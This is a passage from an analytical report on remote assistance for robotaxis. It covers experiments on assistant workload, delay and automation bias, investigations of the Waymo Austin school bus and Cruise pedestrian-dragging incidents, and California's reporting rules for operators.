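The same experiment tested one person helping between one and four cars. All the requests arrived together, and the person had two minutes to get every car past the road works. One person can help several cars because a car needs no attention while it follows the path it has just received.

Workload rose from 5.5 points with one car to 7.8 with two, 8.9 with three and 9.5 with four. More than half of the increase came with the second car. The cars' paths also became less accurate, and the index of distance from the lane centre was 17% higher with two cars than with one, 34% higher with three and 25% higher with four. As the number of cars grew, people missed more requests and stopped cars waited longer for attention. Both problems were worst when people had to draw paths and mildest when they chose from proposed ones.

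The researchers suggest that one to three cars may be a workable range and favour two, partly because they appear to have misread their results as showing that participants were most satisfied with two. Lower scores on their scale mean greater satisfaction, and participants were significantly more satisfied with one car than with two. The abstract contains the same mistake. It reports that proposed paths led to lower satisfaction, but that method had the best satisfaction score. The other measures still support two cars as feasible, but they do not show that two are better than one.

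Handling two cars at once increases a centre's capacity only if each request takes less than twice as long. For example, if each request takes 60% longer when an assistant switches between two cars, the assistant completes 25% more requests an hour, but each car waits longer for a complete answer. This may help when cars would otherwise be in a queue and be a poor choice when other assistants are free.

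ROADS also tested an easy kind of switching, because all the cars were at similar road works. If switching from a car at road works to one facing a police officer's hand signals takes close to the 28 seconds in Karlsruhe, little of the advantage may remain.

Walocha and colleagues increased mental load with a memory task rather than more cars. While participants helped a car, they heard a digit every five seconds and had to say whether it matched an earlier one. In the easier version they compared it with the previous digit, and in the harder version with the one before that.

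| | No memory task | Easier memory task | Harder memory task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload, from 1 to 21 | 6.6 | 8.9 | 10.5 |
| Time to start helping the car | 7.0 seconds | 6.1 seconds | 6.0 seconds |
| Time to complete the request | 43.9 seconds | 40.8 seconds | 47.5 seconds |

People finished the requests 17% more slowly with the harder memory task than with the easier one. They were also slower with no memory task than with the easier one, but this is probably from practice, because everyone did the requests without a memory task first. The comparison between the two memory tasks is fairer because their order was random.

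Average workload stayed below the middle of the scale even with the harder task. *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023), an evaluation of the same workstation with the same participants, concludes that the load was manageable for simple, routine requests. However, remembering digits is a poor substitute for assisting a second car, because no one's trip depends on the digits and the task does not use the screens needed for the first car.

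The Braunschweig team also tried to detect overload automatically, so that a centre could simplify an assistant's display or pass work to someone else. Software that used pupil size and skin conductance identified the right one of three workload levels 58% of the time, against 33% by chance. It correctly judged whether a person had any memory task 77% of the time, but always guessing "yes" would have been right 67% of the time, because two thirds of the sessions included one. A centre that relied on these estimates would often send help to an assistant by mistake.

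### How much delay is tolerable

The 300-millisecond figure in the report from Senator Markey's office comes from a simulator experiment on remote driving that Stefan Neumeier and colleagues published in 2019. Its 28 participants drove with delays of 0, 150 or 300 milliseconds in situations including a course marked by pylons, a double curve and parking. *Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026) summarises the results as showing that a delay of 150 milliseconds did not significantly impair driving, while 300 milliseconds clearly did in complex situations, particularly among the pylons, but was often tolerable in simple or slow ones.

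The same number has therefore served as both a warning and an acceptable limit. In a September 2019 talk, *Measuring the Feasibility of Teleoperated Driving in Mobile Networks*, Neumeier listed a maximum latency of 250 milliseconds for remote driving and described 300 as tolerable.

Trautmannsheimer and colleagues tested longer delays. Each of their 25 participants drove five times through a simulated route with hazards such as a rolling box, pedestrians leaving a bus and a faulty railway crossing. The team added 100 or 300 milliseconds to the system's existing delay of about 413 milliseconds, for a total of roughly 500 or 700 milliseconds. They also varied the video quality.

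Longer delays and poorer video each put more strain on the drivers and made their performance modestly worse. With 300 milliseconds added and moderate video quality, average speed stayed within 2 km/h of the best conditions. With the same delay and poor video, the team could not establish that speed stayed within that margin. The result makes it unlikely that remote driving suddenly becomes impossible at 300 milliseconds, though keeping up speed does not prove that people drove as safely. What a delay figure includes also matters, because a company that reports only transmission time leaves out the cameras, video processing and screens, which can add more delay than the network.

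These experiments don't establish a comparable limit for remote assistance, because the ROADS team deliberately excluded network delay and the Braunschweig and Karlsruhe teams used recorded scenes. Their timings still suggest that transmission delay is a minor part of the problem. If an assistant takes 35 seconds to answer, an extra 300 milliseconds lengthens the exchange by less than 1%. In those 35 seconds, a pedestrian walking at normal speed covers almost 50 metres, so the scene can change before the answer arrives. One of Tener and Lanir's experts raised the same problem with drawing a path, which creates "something static in a dynamic world".

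The tolerable delay in remote assistance depends on how quickly the assistant's answer goes out of date and how well the car can detect that it has. An answer about something fixed, such as which lane the cones close, is still good after 35 seconds, but an answer about whether a gap in traffic is large enough may be wrong after two. Experimenters could measure how much delay is tolerable by changing the scene after the assistant has looked at it and counting how often the car acts on an outdated answer.

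Short movement commands are an exception, because the person relies on the video to decide when to stop. At 2 mph, a car moves 27 centimetres in 300 milliseconds, which could matter next to a kerb or another car. Poor video is also a bigger concern for an assistant than the experiments on driving might suggest, because many requests depend on a small detail such as a temporary sign or a hand signal.

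### When the car suggests the answer

A car stopped at the cones could send its remote assistant an open question, such as "Which lane is open?", or a yes-or-no question, such as "Is the left lane open?" The yes-or-no question contains the software's guess, and an assistant who is busy or trusts the software may agree too readily. Researchers call this automation bias. It is a practical concern because a Waymo assistant has already given a wrong answer about a school bus in Austin.

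ROADS and the Braunschweig and Karlsruhe studies did not vary the wording of requests or measure how often people accepted a bad suggestion. In the Braunschweig puddle scene, the right response was always to let the car continue, so someone who approved it without looking would have done as well as someone who checked, and would have finished sooner. In ROADS, people never faced a set of proposed paths that were all unsuitable. Choosing a proposed path may therefore have been easy partly because people did not have to check it carefully.

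Four of the 14 experts in Tener and Lanir's study were reluctant to use the U-turn that the interface suggested at the busy junction, because it would not get the car into the traffic it needed to join. This shows that experienced people can recognise an unhelpful option, but these experts had unlimited time and were explaining their thoughts to a researcher, and both conditions encourage checking.

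An interface's layout, like its wording, can influence the remote assistant's answer. Tener and Lanir's design shows the commands that fit the software's diagnosis of the problem and puts the full list under another tab. This saves time when the diagnosis is right, but if the software has mistaken a broken-down lorry for a queue of traffic, the screen may show "wait" while the command to go around the lorry is under the other tab.

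A company would struggle to detect automation bias from its approval rate. Suppose assistants review 100 plans, of which five are wrong, and always approve the 95 good ones. Careful assistants who catch four of the five mistakes approve 96 plans, including one wrong one. Hurried assistants who catch only two approve 98, including three wrong ones. The approval rate differs by only two percentage points, but the hurried assistants let through three times as many wrong plans.

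Managers could measure how often wrong suggestions mislead assistants by occasionally giving them a recorded scene with a wrong suggestion and a known correct answer. Asking other assistants a neutral question about the same scene would separate the effect of the suggestion from the difficulty of the scene.

### From the laboratory to a working centre

Few participants in these experiments work as remote assistants. Those in ROADS were 18 to 28 years old and had never operated a vehicle remotely. Those in Braunschweig were qualified engineers and technicians but received only brief training. Tener and Lanir's participants had much more experience, but mostly from driving unmanned ground vehicles rather than advising robotaxis. Professional assistants would probably be faster. Answer times in Karlsruhe fell within a single session, which suggests how much practice helps. But professionals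 might also check plans less carefully after approving thousands of good ones.

Wolf and Diermeyer list eight earlier studies of remote-operation interfaces, only three of which concern remote assistance. All three used click-through prototypes, with 13, 34 and 14 participants. In such a test, a bad answer has no consequences, and the participant never sees how a real car would respond to it.

The sessions were also much shorter than a working shift. A Karlsruhe session lasted about 45 to 50 minutes, with three to eight seconds between one answer and the next request. ROADS took about 80 minutes and the Braunschweig experiment two and a half hours, including preparation. Assistants at the companies that answered Markey work shifts of roughly eight to 12 hours. Walocha and colleagues found no significant change in blinking or eyelid opening, which they use as signs of fatigue, but they attribute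 this to the short test. None of the three experiments tested the effect of having too little to do, which may be a problem for an assistant late in a quiet night shift.

Small experiments are least informative about rare, serious mistakes. The 23 participants in ROADS handled 690 requests in total. Even if none of their answers had been dangerous, the true rate could have been as high as one in 230, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a centre that answered 4,200 requests in an hour would give about 18 dangerous answers. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000, researchers would need about 300,000 requests without a dangerous answer, which only an operating fleet could supply.

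## Investigated incidents: the Austin school bus and the Cruise crash

The best evidence about serious mistakes in remote assistance comes from investigations of road incidents. Official records describe its role in two well-known cases. In Austin, Texas, in January 2026, a Waymo car sent a sensible question about a school bus, and a remote assistant answered it incorrectly. In San Francisco in October 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian before any remote assistant could advise it.

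### The school bus on East Oltorf Street

The fullest account of the Austin case is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. At about 7:55 am on 12 January, a school bus stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. The road has no central divider, and Texas law required oncoming traffic to stop too. An empty Waymo car was the first oncoming vehicle to stop.

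Three cars passed the bus on its own side of the road. The stopped Waymo car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed in the lane to the Waymo car's right, and then an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the stopped bus, without a crash. The Waymo car was the only driverless one the NTSB identified.

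Shepardson (2026) writes in the Reuters report *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* that the passing cars prompted the Waymo car to send its question. The NTSB gives no reason for the request. If the passing cars did prompt it, the software treated other drivers' violations as evidence that the law did not apply.

The incident came after a recall meant to fix the problem. On 10 December 2025, Waymo notified NHTSA that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles for a software update because a fault could make them slow down or stop for a school bus and then drive on. Waymo said it had finished updating the cars on 17 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The car on East Oltorf Street used the driving system covered by the recall, so it should have had the new software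 for eight weeks by then.

By December, Texas officials had counted at least 19 times that Waymo cars had illegally passed school buses since the start of the school year. The total was about two dozen by January, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). A remote assistant's wrong answer is confirmed in the January case, but it does not explain the other passings, which may not have involved an assistant. Waymo said that a software problem had contributed to the earlier ones. Only Waymo's logs, not the bus cameras, can show whether a car passed on its own or on an assistant's advice.

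### Why the wrong answer took effect

The car was correct to treat the situation as uncertain and stop. It would have obeyed the law if it had stayed there until the bus's stop arms folded away, but in this case the request for help led it to drive on illegally.

The NTSB has not explained why the assistant answered "No". The wording of the question suggested a school bus with its signals on, so the assistant did not simply agree with the software's guess. The passing cars may have made the signals look inactive, the view may have been poor, or the assistant may have pressed the wrong button. The NTSB also has not published the time between the question and the answer.

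Part of the difficulty was that the question combined two facts, so "no" could mean either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. If a separate question had covered the stop arms, the car's software could have compared the answer with what the cameras detected and identified a contradiction.

No onboard check kept the car from acting on the answer. The danger was that a child might step into the road, but the lane past the bus was probably clear, so a check for obstacles would have found nothing wrong.

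A better check would reflect that a wrong "No" could kill a child, whereas a wrong "Yes" only keeps the car waiting a little longer. Waymo could require two assistants to answer "No" independently before a car passes a possible school bus. If, for illustration, each were wrong 1% of the time and their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong once in 10,000 cases. The real improvement would be smaller, because a poor camera view would mislead both of them. Waymo could also have the car stay stopped while its own software detects an extended stop arm, regardless of the assistants' answers.

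This error is relevant to the dispute about Waymo's staff in the Philippines because the assistant worked at a US centre. Moving all the work to the United States would not have prevented it. Knowing Texas road rules would not have helped much either, since the question was only about what was visible. One error is not enough to tell whether American or Philippine assistants make more mistakes.

### Waymo's response and Koopman's questions

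When the NTSB opened its investigation in January, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, pointed out that none of the school bus incidents had involved a collision. He was confident that the company's cars were safer around school buses than human drivers, Claims Journal reported. After the preliminary report came out in March, Waymo told Reuters that it appreciated the NTSB's work. Waymo did not explain the assistant's answer in either statement. It had refused a request from Austin's school district to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until the company could be sure its cars would obey the law.

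Koopman wrote *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* before the assistant's answer became public. He asks when a company should take its cars off the road once it knows they are breaking a traffic law, and how anyone can trust a company's claim to have fixed the problem after two failed attempts. The cars may have behaved this way for a long time without Waymo noticing or acting, or the behaviour may have been new in autumn 2025, in which case Waymo's testing missed it. Koopman argues that the second possibility would weaken safety claims based on millions of past miles, because the cars drove those miles on different software.

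Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's record of school bus violations was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers, while Waymo claims its record is better. Settling this would require counts of how many stopped buses Waymo's cars and human drivers each met, which neither Koopman nor Peña gives. The other cars on East Oltorf Street show that people break this law too, but not how often.

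Koopman also writes that a person who committed dozens of such violations would probably have lost their licence, and he suggests a similar points system for driverless fleets. The comparison is a little unfair, since a fleet drives far more than any one person, but a points system could allow for mileage. Most of the reports of these violations came from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras, while reports from Atlanta relied on people who happened to see a violation.

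His question about failed fixes also applies to the remote centre, because checking that retraining an assistant has worked is harder than testing updated software on recordings of old incidents.

### What investigators have found since

Waymo's cars continued to pass school buses. The NTSB added a 25 March incident to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* (2026).

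On 6 November, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether an earlier recall had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the software fix was complete. The total number of incidents is not public.

This shows that the fix did not end the problem, though it may still have reduced it. Waymo completed the update about three months into the school year, so NHTSA may have been counting incidents for much longer after the fix than before it. Waymo says it has received no citation involving a school bus since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*). That is some evidence of improvement, though a car can illegally pass a bus without being cited.

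In its query, NHTSA will also look for the causes of the later incidents. If assistants' answers contributed to several of them, better detection of flashing lights would not be enough, and NHTSA would have to examine how Waymo words its questions and checks the answers. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause of the January incident. Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. The NTSB's recommendations will not be binding.

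### The Cruise crash, second by second

Cruise commissioned two outside investigations after its crash and included both in a January 2024 filing to the CPUC (Cruise, 2024). The engineering consultancy Exponent reconstructed the crash, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company had told officials.

At 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. A woman was crossing the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking and threw her in front of the Cruise car, which hit her at 18.6 mph and ran over her. The Nissan's driver fled.

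What the Cruise car did next made her injuries worse.

| Time after the Cruise car hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The car detects a collision and classifies it as a side impact |
| 1.78 seconds | The car stops |
| 1.83 seconds | It starts moving again to pull over |
| Within 5 seconds | Remote assistants in Arizona connect to the car |
| 5.8 seconds | The car detects a problem with its wheels and begins to stop |
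| 8.8 seconds | It comes to its final stop, about 20 feet further on |

Exponent traced the second movement mainly to the wrong classification. The software determined where a collision had happened from where it had been tracking objects just before. The woman was so low and close that the car's laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, and the software placed her at the side of the car. If the software had identified a frontal impact of this kind, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed there. Because it registered a side impact, the car instead looked for a place to stop in the outermost lane.

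The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not accept the position. The car drove on, reaching 7.7 mph with the woman underneath.

The software had also stopped recognising her as a pedestrian, but Exponent found that this made no difference to the second movement, because after a collision the system treated everything other than a vehicle as a possible person. Better pedestrian recognition would therefore not have been enough to keep the car still, as the system also had to locate her.

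The car stopped after 20 feet partly by chance. The woman's body made the wheels rotate differently, which the software registered as a fault. Otherwise, the car could have continued for up to 100 feet looking for a place to pull over.

### Whether a person could have intervened

The Cruise car contacted remote assistance within seconds of the impact but did not wait for a reply. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) concludes from the two investigations that assistants connected while the car was still dragging the pedestrian. In interviews with Cruise the following week, one assistant recalled seeing her thrown onto the bonnet and hearing bumps. Another recalled that the car "was already pulling over to the side".

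The programmer Dan Luu's notes on the Quinn Emanuel report reproduce a different version. In a message the next morning, Cruise's chief operating officer wrote that the car had moved one or two lengths "before RA connection", meaning before remote assistance connected. He was repeating what he had heard in a meeting, so the assistants' accounts are better evidence. But Quinn Emanuel could not interview the assistants, and they saw the video with a slight delay.

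On either account, nobody could have prevented the second movement, because the car paused for only a twentieth of a second. An assistant who connected after five seconds had less than one second before the car began to stop by itself. In the Braunschweig experiment, people took six to seven seconds to start working on a request. If the car had continued for the full 100 feet, the extra 80 feet would have taken about seven seconds at 7.7 mph, and an assistant with a stop button might have stopped it before the end.

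A remote assistant could have helped much more if the car had stayed where it was. The woman's lower legs were visible in a side camera throughout, and the assistants had audio. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have investigated before moving again. Koopman argues that a brief wait for remote assistance is justified after any detected collision. He suspects that criticism of Cruise's cars for blocking streets had encouraged the company to make them pull over quickly.

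Such a rule would add very little work for assistants. Companies reported 927 crashes of automated vehicles to NHTSA in the year before June 2026, according to the California State Assembly, which is two or three a day nationwide. False alarms would raise the number, since a car may mistake a pothole for a collision. Each wait could block a lane for a few minutes, but that is much less serious than the risk of driving over someone.

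Cruise's staff briefly had a different explanation. According to notes from a meeting the morning after the crash, Remote Assistance had characterised it as a "minor collision", which made pulling over a permissible response. This cannot have been the cause, because the car moved again 1.83 seconds after the impact, too soon for an assistant to have assessed the crash. Assistants may have used the label afterwards, since Cruise's incident team first recorded the crash as minor and upgraded it about two hours later.

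The remote centre helped later in the evening, when emergency crews used the car's audio link to ask the assistants to keep the car still while they freed the woman. But Koopman found no sign that anyone at Cruise had called the emergency services. A bystander had called them two minutes after the crash.

### What Cruise left out

The assistants had seen and heard part of the crash as it happened, but the information reached Cruise's managers slowly. At 3:45 am, an engineer studying data from the remote centre told colleagues that the car had moved again, apparently with the woman underneath. By morning more than 100 employees knew. Cruise did not interview the assistants, who were contractors, until 10 October.

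On 3 October, Cruise briefed the San Francisco mayor's office, NHTSA and the DMV. Staff planned to play a 45-second video of the whole event and answer any questions. According to Quinn Emanuel, connection problems probably kept officials from seeing the video properly in all three meetings, and no one from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The DMV maintains that the footage it saw ended at the first stop.

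Before the meeting, NHTSA had asked whether a remote assistant could tell that a pedestrian was trapped. Cruise's engineer answered yes at the meeting. He also said, or agreed, that the last thing anyone would want is to move a car with a person underneath. He was probably talking about the rescue, but he did not mention that the Cruise car had already moved with the pedestrian underneath it.

The account Cruise gave the CPUC was especially misleading about remote assistance. In the sworn *Declaration of Ashlyn Kong in Support of Order to Show Cause* (2023), Kong, a CPUC analyst, recalls a Cruise manager telling her by telephone on 3 October that after the collision the car "immediately stopped and contacted remote assistance". The car did both, but the manager's statement omits the 20 feet it travelled in between, which suggests that the car stayed still and left the next decision to a person.

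Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also omitted the dragging. A paralegal prepared them with little supervision from the company's lawyers. The third report, in early November, included the dragging after General Motors pressed for a fuller account. Cruise had been more open with the city's police, fire and transport agencies, which saw the full video on 3 October and discussed the dragging with the company.

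Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise had meant to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude. But it recorded second-hand accounts that an employee was relieved the DMV had not noticed the dragging. The firm did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, notes that the firm's clients included General Motors as well as Cruise, and that the report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions. These limits weaken the report's judgement about intent more than its account of what Cruise omitted, which rests largely on Cruise's own messages.

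The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, and the company never regained permission to operate in California without a human driver. In November, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles, acknowledging in its filing that a car might wrongly pull over after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground in its path. Fortune reported that General Motors replaced nearly all of Cruise's management and laid off almost a quarter of its staff.

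According to Cruise's filing, the CPUC ordered the company in December to show why it should not be sanctioned for giving incomplete information and making misleading public comments. Cruise offered a settlement the next month.

### A collision in Santa Monica

Eleven days after the Austin incident, another assistant in Novi dealt with the aftermath of a collision. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car travelling at 17 mph near a school in Santa Monica, California, on the morning of 23 January. A nine-year-old girl ran into the road from between two cars. The car braked but hit her, at less than 6 mph according to Waymo. She walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

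The car stopped in its lane almost at once. The assistant called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until the police arrived. In San Francisco, the Cruise car moved first and a bystander made the emergency call. The preliminary report does not say whether Waymo's software always waits for a person after a collision or did so only in this case.

Remote assistance had no part in the collision itself, according to the NTSB's account, and could not realistically have prevented it. At 17 mph a car travels 7.6 metres every second, and an exchange with a remote assistant takes several seconds, so the car has to respond to a child running into the road without remote help.

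### Three kinds of failure

Remote assistance can fail because the car acts without asking for help, or because the answer it gets is wrong or late. The incidents with a clear record can be sorted by these causes.

| Failure | Incident | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| The car acted without asking or waiting | Cruise crash, October 2023; Zoox car that drove into smoke, 2026 | Better detection, and a rule to stay still after a collision |
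| The answer was wrong | School bus in Austin, January 2026 | Separate questions, a second opinion, or a check against the car's own sensors |
| The answer came late | San Francisco power failure, December 2025 | Fewer unnecessary requests, or more assistants |

The Cruise crash belongs in the first row even though the car contacted the remote centre. The assistants connected quickly, but the software had not referred any decision to them. The Zoox car did not detect the smoke in time, so it did not request help before it drove in.

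More staff would mainly reduce late answers. They would not have changed the outcome of the Cruise crash, and in Austin they would have helped only if Waymo had used them to check each other's answers. The remedies can also conflict, because a rule that makes cars request help more often increases the centre's workload, and a second opinion roughly doubles the staff time for each question. It therefore makes sense to reserve both for rare situations that could be deadly, such as collisions and encounters with school buses.

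Outsiders are also much less likely to discover a remote assistant's wrong answer than a late one, because a late answer can leave a car visibly stopped in the street, while a wrong answer usually looks like an ordinary driving error. In Austin, the bus's cameras recorded the violation, but the assistant's "No" became public only because federal investigators examined the exchange between the car and the remote centre.

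## What operators must report to regulators

Apart from investigations such as the one in Austin, regulators rely on routine reports. A robotaxi company in California files them under a federal crash-reporting order, the DMV's permit rules and the CPUC's rules for paid passenger services. None of the three requires it to report how many help sessions its vehicles open or how many wrong answers its assistants give.

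### Federal crash reports

NHTSA's Standing General Order 2021-01 requires companies to report crashes of vehicles whose automated driving system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. Companies report the most serious crashes within five days and others monthly. A robotaxi that blocks a street for an hour does not appear in these reports unless it is in a crash or contributes to one between other vehicles.

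A company can mention remote assistance in its written description of a crash, but how much the description reveals depends largely on the company's candour. Cruise's first two reports on its October 2023 crash did not mention that the car had dragged a pedestrian. Companies can also claim confidentiality for the description. San Francisco's transport agency noted, in comments written with the city's police and fire departments, that NHTSA withholds the location and date of each crash, although Waymo publishes both for its own crashes (SFMTA, 2025).

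California's new rules for commercial fleets, in the California DMV's *Order to Adopt* on deployment, require operators to give the state a full copy of each federal report on a crash in California. The rules also keep the June 2025 federal requirements in force in the state if NHTSA rescinds its order.

The DMV can demand more data about a crash, such as video and the braking and steering commands from the 30 seconds before it. That period may be too short to show an assistant's role. People in the Braunschweig experiment took 32 to 51 seconds on average to complete a request, so a car could have sent its request before the 30 seconds began. The DMV can also ask for the earlier exchange, but it would first have to suspect that one took place.

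### Why disengagement reports missed remote assistance

For years, the best-known public data on self-driving cars came from California's disengagement reports, in which companies told the DMV how often their test cars had left autonomous mode. The reports contained almost no information about remote assistance, though many readers treated the numbers as a measure of how much human help the cars needed.

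Only companies with testing permits had to file the reports, and only for test driving. Companies did not have to include miles driven under a deployment permit, which allows commercial service. The reports therefore left out most of the driving by the largest driverless fleets.

Remote advice also does not end autonomous mode. In its earlier testing rules, California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defined that mode as one in which hardware and software, "remote and/or on-board", perform the driving task, with or without a person supervising. If an assistant told a car at the traffic cones that the right lane was open, the software was still driving, so the operator had no disengagement to report, no matter how often the car requested advice.

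Researchers who needed a request rate, such as Hampshire and colleagues in their staffing forecast, used disengagements anyway because they had nothing better.

The California DMV dropped the reports for a different reason, which was that they "did not provide meaningful safety insights", according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. Companies had to report every deactivation, including precautionary ones. A test driver who took over early near a group of children added to the company's total, but might not have done so by waiting to see what the car would do. A company could therefore improve its figures by telling its drivers to take more risks.

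### The DMV's reports since April 2026

The new rules replaced disengagements with several narrower measures. Monthly reports on test vehicles began on 26 August 2026, and the first quarterly reports on commercial fleets were due by 30 September, according to the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), a memo to manufacturers.

| Report | Test vehicles | Commercial robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
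| Crashes | Copy of the federal report | Copy of the federal report |
| Immobilizations | Monthly, for driverless vehicles | Quarterly |
| System failures | Monthly, when a test driver takes over | None in practice |
| Hard braking | Monthly | Not required |
| Miles driven | Monthly, for each vehicle | Quarterly, for each vehicle |

A vehicle immobilization occurs when a driverless vehicle stops in an active travel lane, cannot continue driving itself, and must be retrieved or driven by a person at the scene or a remote driver. A car that waits ten minutes for advice and then continues driving itself does not count, even if it blocks traffic.

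For each immobilization, the company reports the place, the time and how many minutes passed before a person drove the vehicle. It also states whether the vehicle blocked an emergency vehicle, interfered with an emergency scene or stopped on rail tracks, and whether another of its vehicles was immobilized within 50 metres.

The California DMV's *Vehicle Immobilization Reporting Template* has a field for efforts to move the vehicle before manual intervention, with remote assistance as one option. It is the only regular DMV report that includes remote assistance by name. It records failed attempts but not successful sessions, so nobody can calculate a success rate from it.

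The form also lets a company report that a vehicle "moved by command issued by the remote assistant". That option is hard to reconcile with the definition, since a vehicle that moves on an assistant's command has not needed retrieval or a driver. Companies might therefore differ on whether to report such cases. Waymo has a tool for prompting a stopped car forward at 2 mph, and could face this question if it began using the tool on public roads.

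California legislators had considered a definition based on time. Drafts of AB 3061, a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have counted stops of 180 seconds. A time limit would include many cars that remote assistants eventually got moving, but also some that were only stuck in a traffic jam.

System failures are malfunctions that keep the driving system from working reliably. A company reports one when it causes a test driver to take over. In commercial service, the requirement applies to Level 3 cars, which have a person in the driver's seat ready to take over. A robotaxi has no such person, so its operator would not have to report a software failure, even if a remote assistant had dealt with the consequences.

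Hard braking means slowing by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph) at a rate above 5 metres per second squared, for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. It could indicate that a car detected a hazard late. A company applying for its first commercial permit must report a year of these events, but once it has the permit, it no longer reports them for its commercial fleet.

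Operators report their mileage to the DMV, but not their number of remote help sessions. If they reported both, the DMV could calculate sessions per mile, which would be much more useful than a count of sessions alone.

### What the DMV learns about the remote centre

The DMV receives a description of remote assistance in the safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a vehicle does not pose an unreasonable risk. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* on testing, whose definitions also apply to commercial fleets, lists what a driverless company must describe:

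- the conditions that trigger remote assistance, the criteria for starting it and the response times
- the data that reaches the assistant, such as camera feeds and vehicle speed
- average and maximum latency, and how the company tested that its operations can cope with them
- the training of remote staff

The company must separately explain how it assigns requests and how it sets the number of agents who have to be available. The DMV can refuse a permit if the answers are incomplete. The seven companies disclosed little of this information to Senator Markey.

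The description of triggers need only be a "broad summary". A company could therefore omit the level of doubt at which a car requests help, which is the important value under the cost rule. The rules also set no maximum for latency or response time. SFMTA warned that the lack of thresholds in the draft could make safety cases ineffectual. The DMV can still reject a design it finds unreasonably dangerous, but a company does not know in advance what response time would be too slow.

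A safety case can also go out of date. A commercial permit does not expire, and the company submits an updated safety case when it wants certain changes, such as a new service area, a new type of road or a top speed more than 15 mph higher. Adding cars within the approved area does not require an update, so a company could double its fleet there without giving the DMV a new account of its response times. Waymo expands into new areas often enough that the DMV should receive updates anyway.

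The draft rules would have given the DMV more information about staffing than the final rules do. California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) describes a proposal to require companies to explain how they would support a vehicle that had reached a minimal risk condition, including the response time and the number and location of staff. The final text mentions only the roles and responsibilities of staff. The DMV had also intended to identify every remote assistant and issue each one a permit, but it kept individual permits only for remote drivers.

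The final duties for the two jobs differ in other ways.

| | Remote assistants | Remote drivers |
|---|---|---|
| State permit | No | Yes |
| Licence | Valid driver's licence | Valid licence for the past three years, with limits on violations and crashes |
| Training | Certification for each type of request | Certification for each type of driving task |
| Fatigue | No specific requirement | Company must describe how it assesses and reduces the risk |
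| Police and fire crews | Must follow their instructions and be able to immobilise the vehicle | Same |

The rules do not require assistants to hold an American licence or work in the United States. The company has to record where each licence was issued, which suggests that the DMV expected licences from different places. The rules appear to allow Waymo's staff in the Philippines to continue working.

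Requiring operators to describe fatigue risks only for remote drivers is harder to justify. A tired remote driver is a more immediate danger, but a remote assistant's lapse can also send a car past children, as the wrong answer in Austin showed.

### Inquiries after an incident

The DMV can find out much more once it knows about a problem. Since 1 July 2026, a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a notice of noncompliance. The company must forward the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it for priority review. This could alert the DMV to an assistant's wrong answer, but only if the car breaks the law in front of an officer. SFMTA asked the DMV to make companies report citations from automatic cameras too. The final rules don't require this, although bus-mounted cameras revealed most of the violations in Austin.

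The DMV can also send a company a request for information after an incident, demanding a full description of the causes and a list of all other incidents of the same type. If the DMV had investigated a case like the one in Austin, it could have asked how many other cars had passed a school bus on an assistant's advice. A company that refuses to answer risks suspension. A credible report from the public or on a public website is enough for the DMV to start a preliminary inquiry.

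These powers are much better suited to finding causes than to measuring routine performance, because a request must concern specific incidents and a help session that ends well does not count as one.

The DMV can restrict a fleet immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard", meaning a substantial likelihood of severe injury before the DMV can complete an investigation. It banned Waymo from state freeways on this ground in November 2026 (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The ban followed incidents in which robotaxis drove through construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

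A construction zone is the standard example of a place where a driverless car should request help. If a car drives into one, its trigger for requesting help may have failed, or it may have followed wrong advice from a remote assistant. These failures need quite different remedies, but the DMV would have to request the records to learn which had occurred, because the regular reports it receives wouldn't identify either one.

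### Stoppage events

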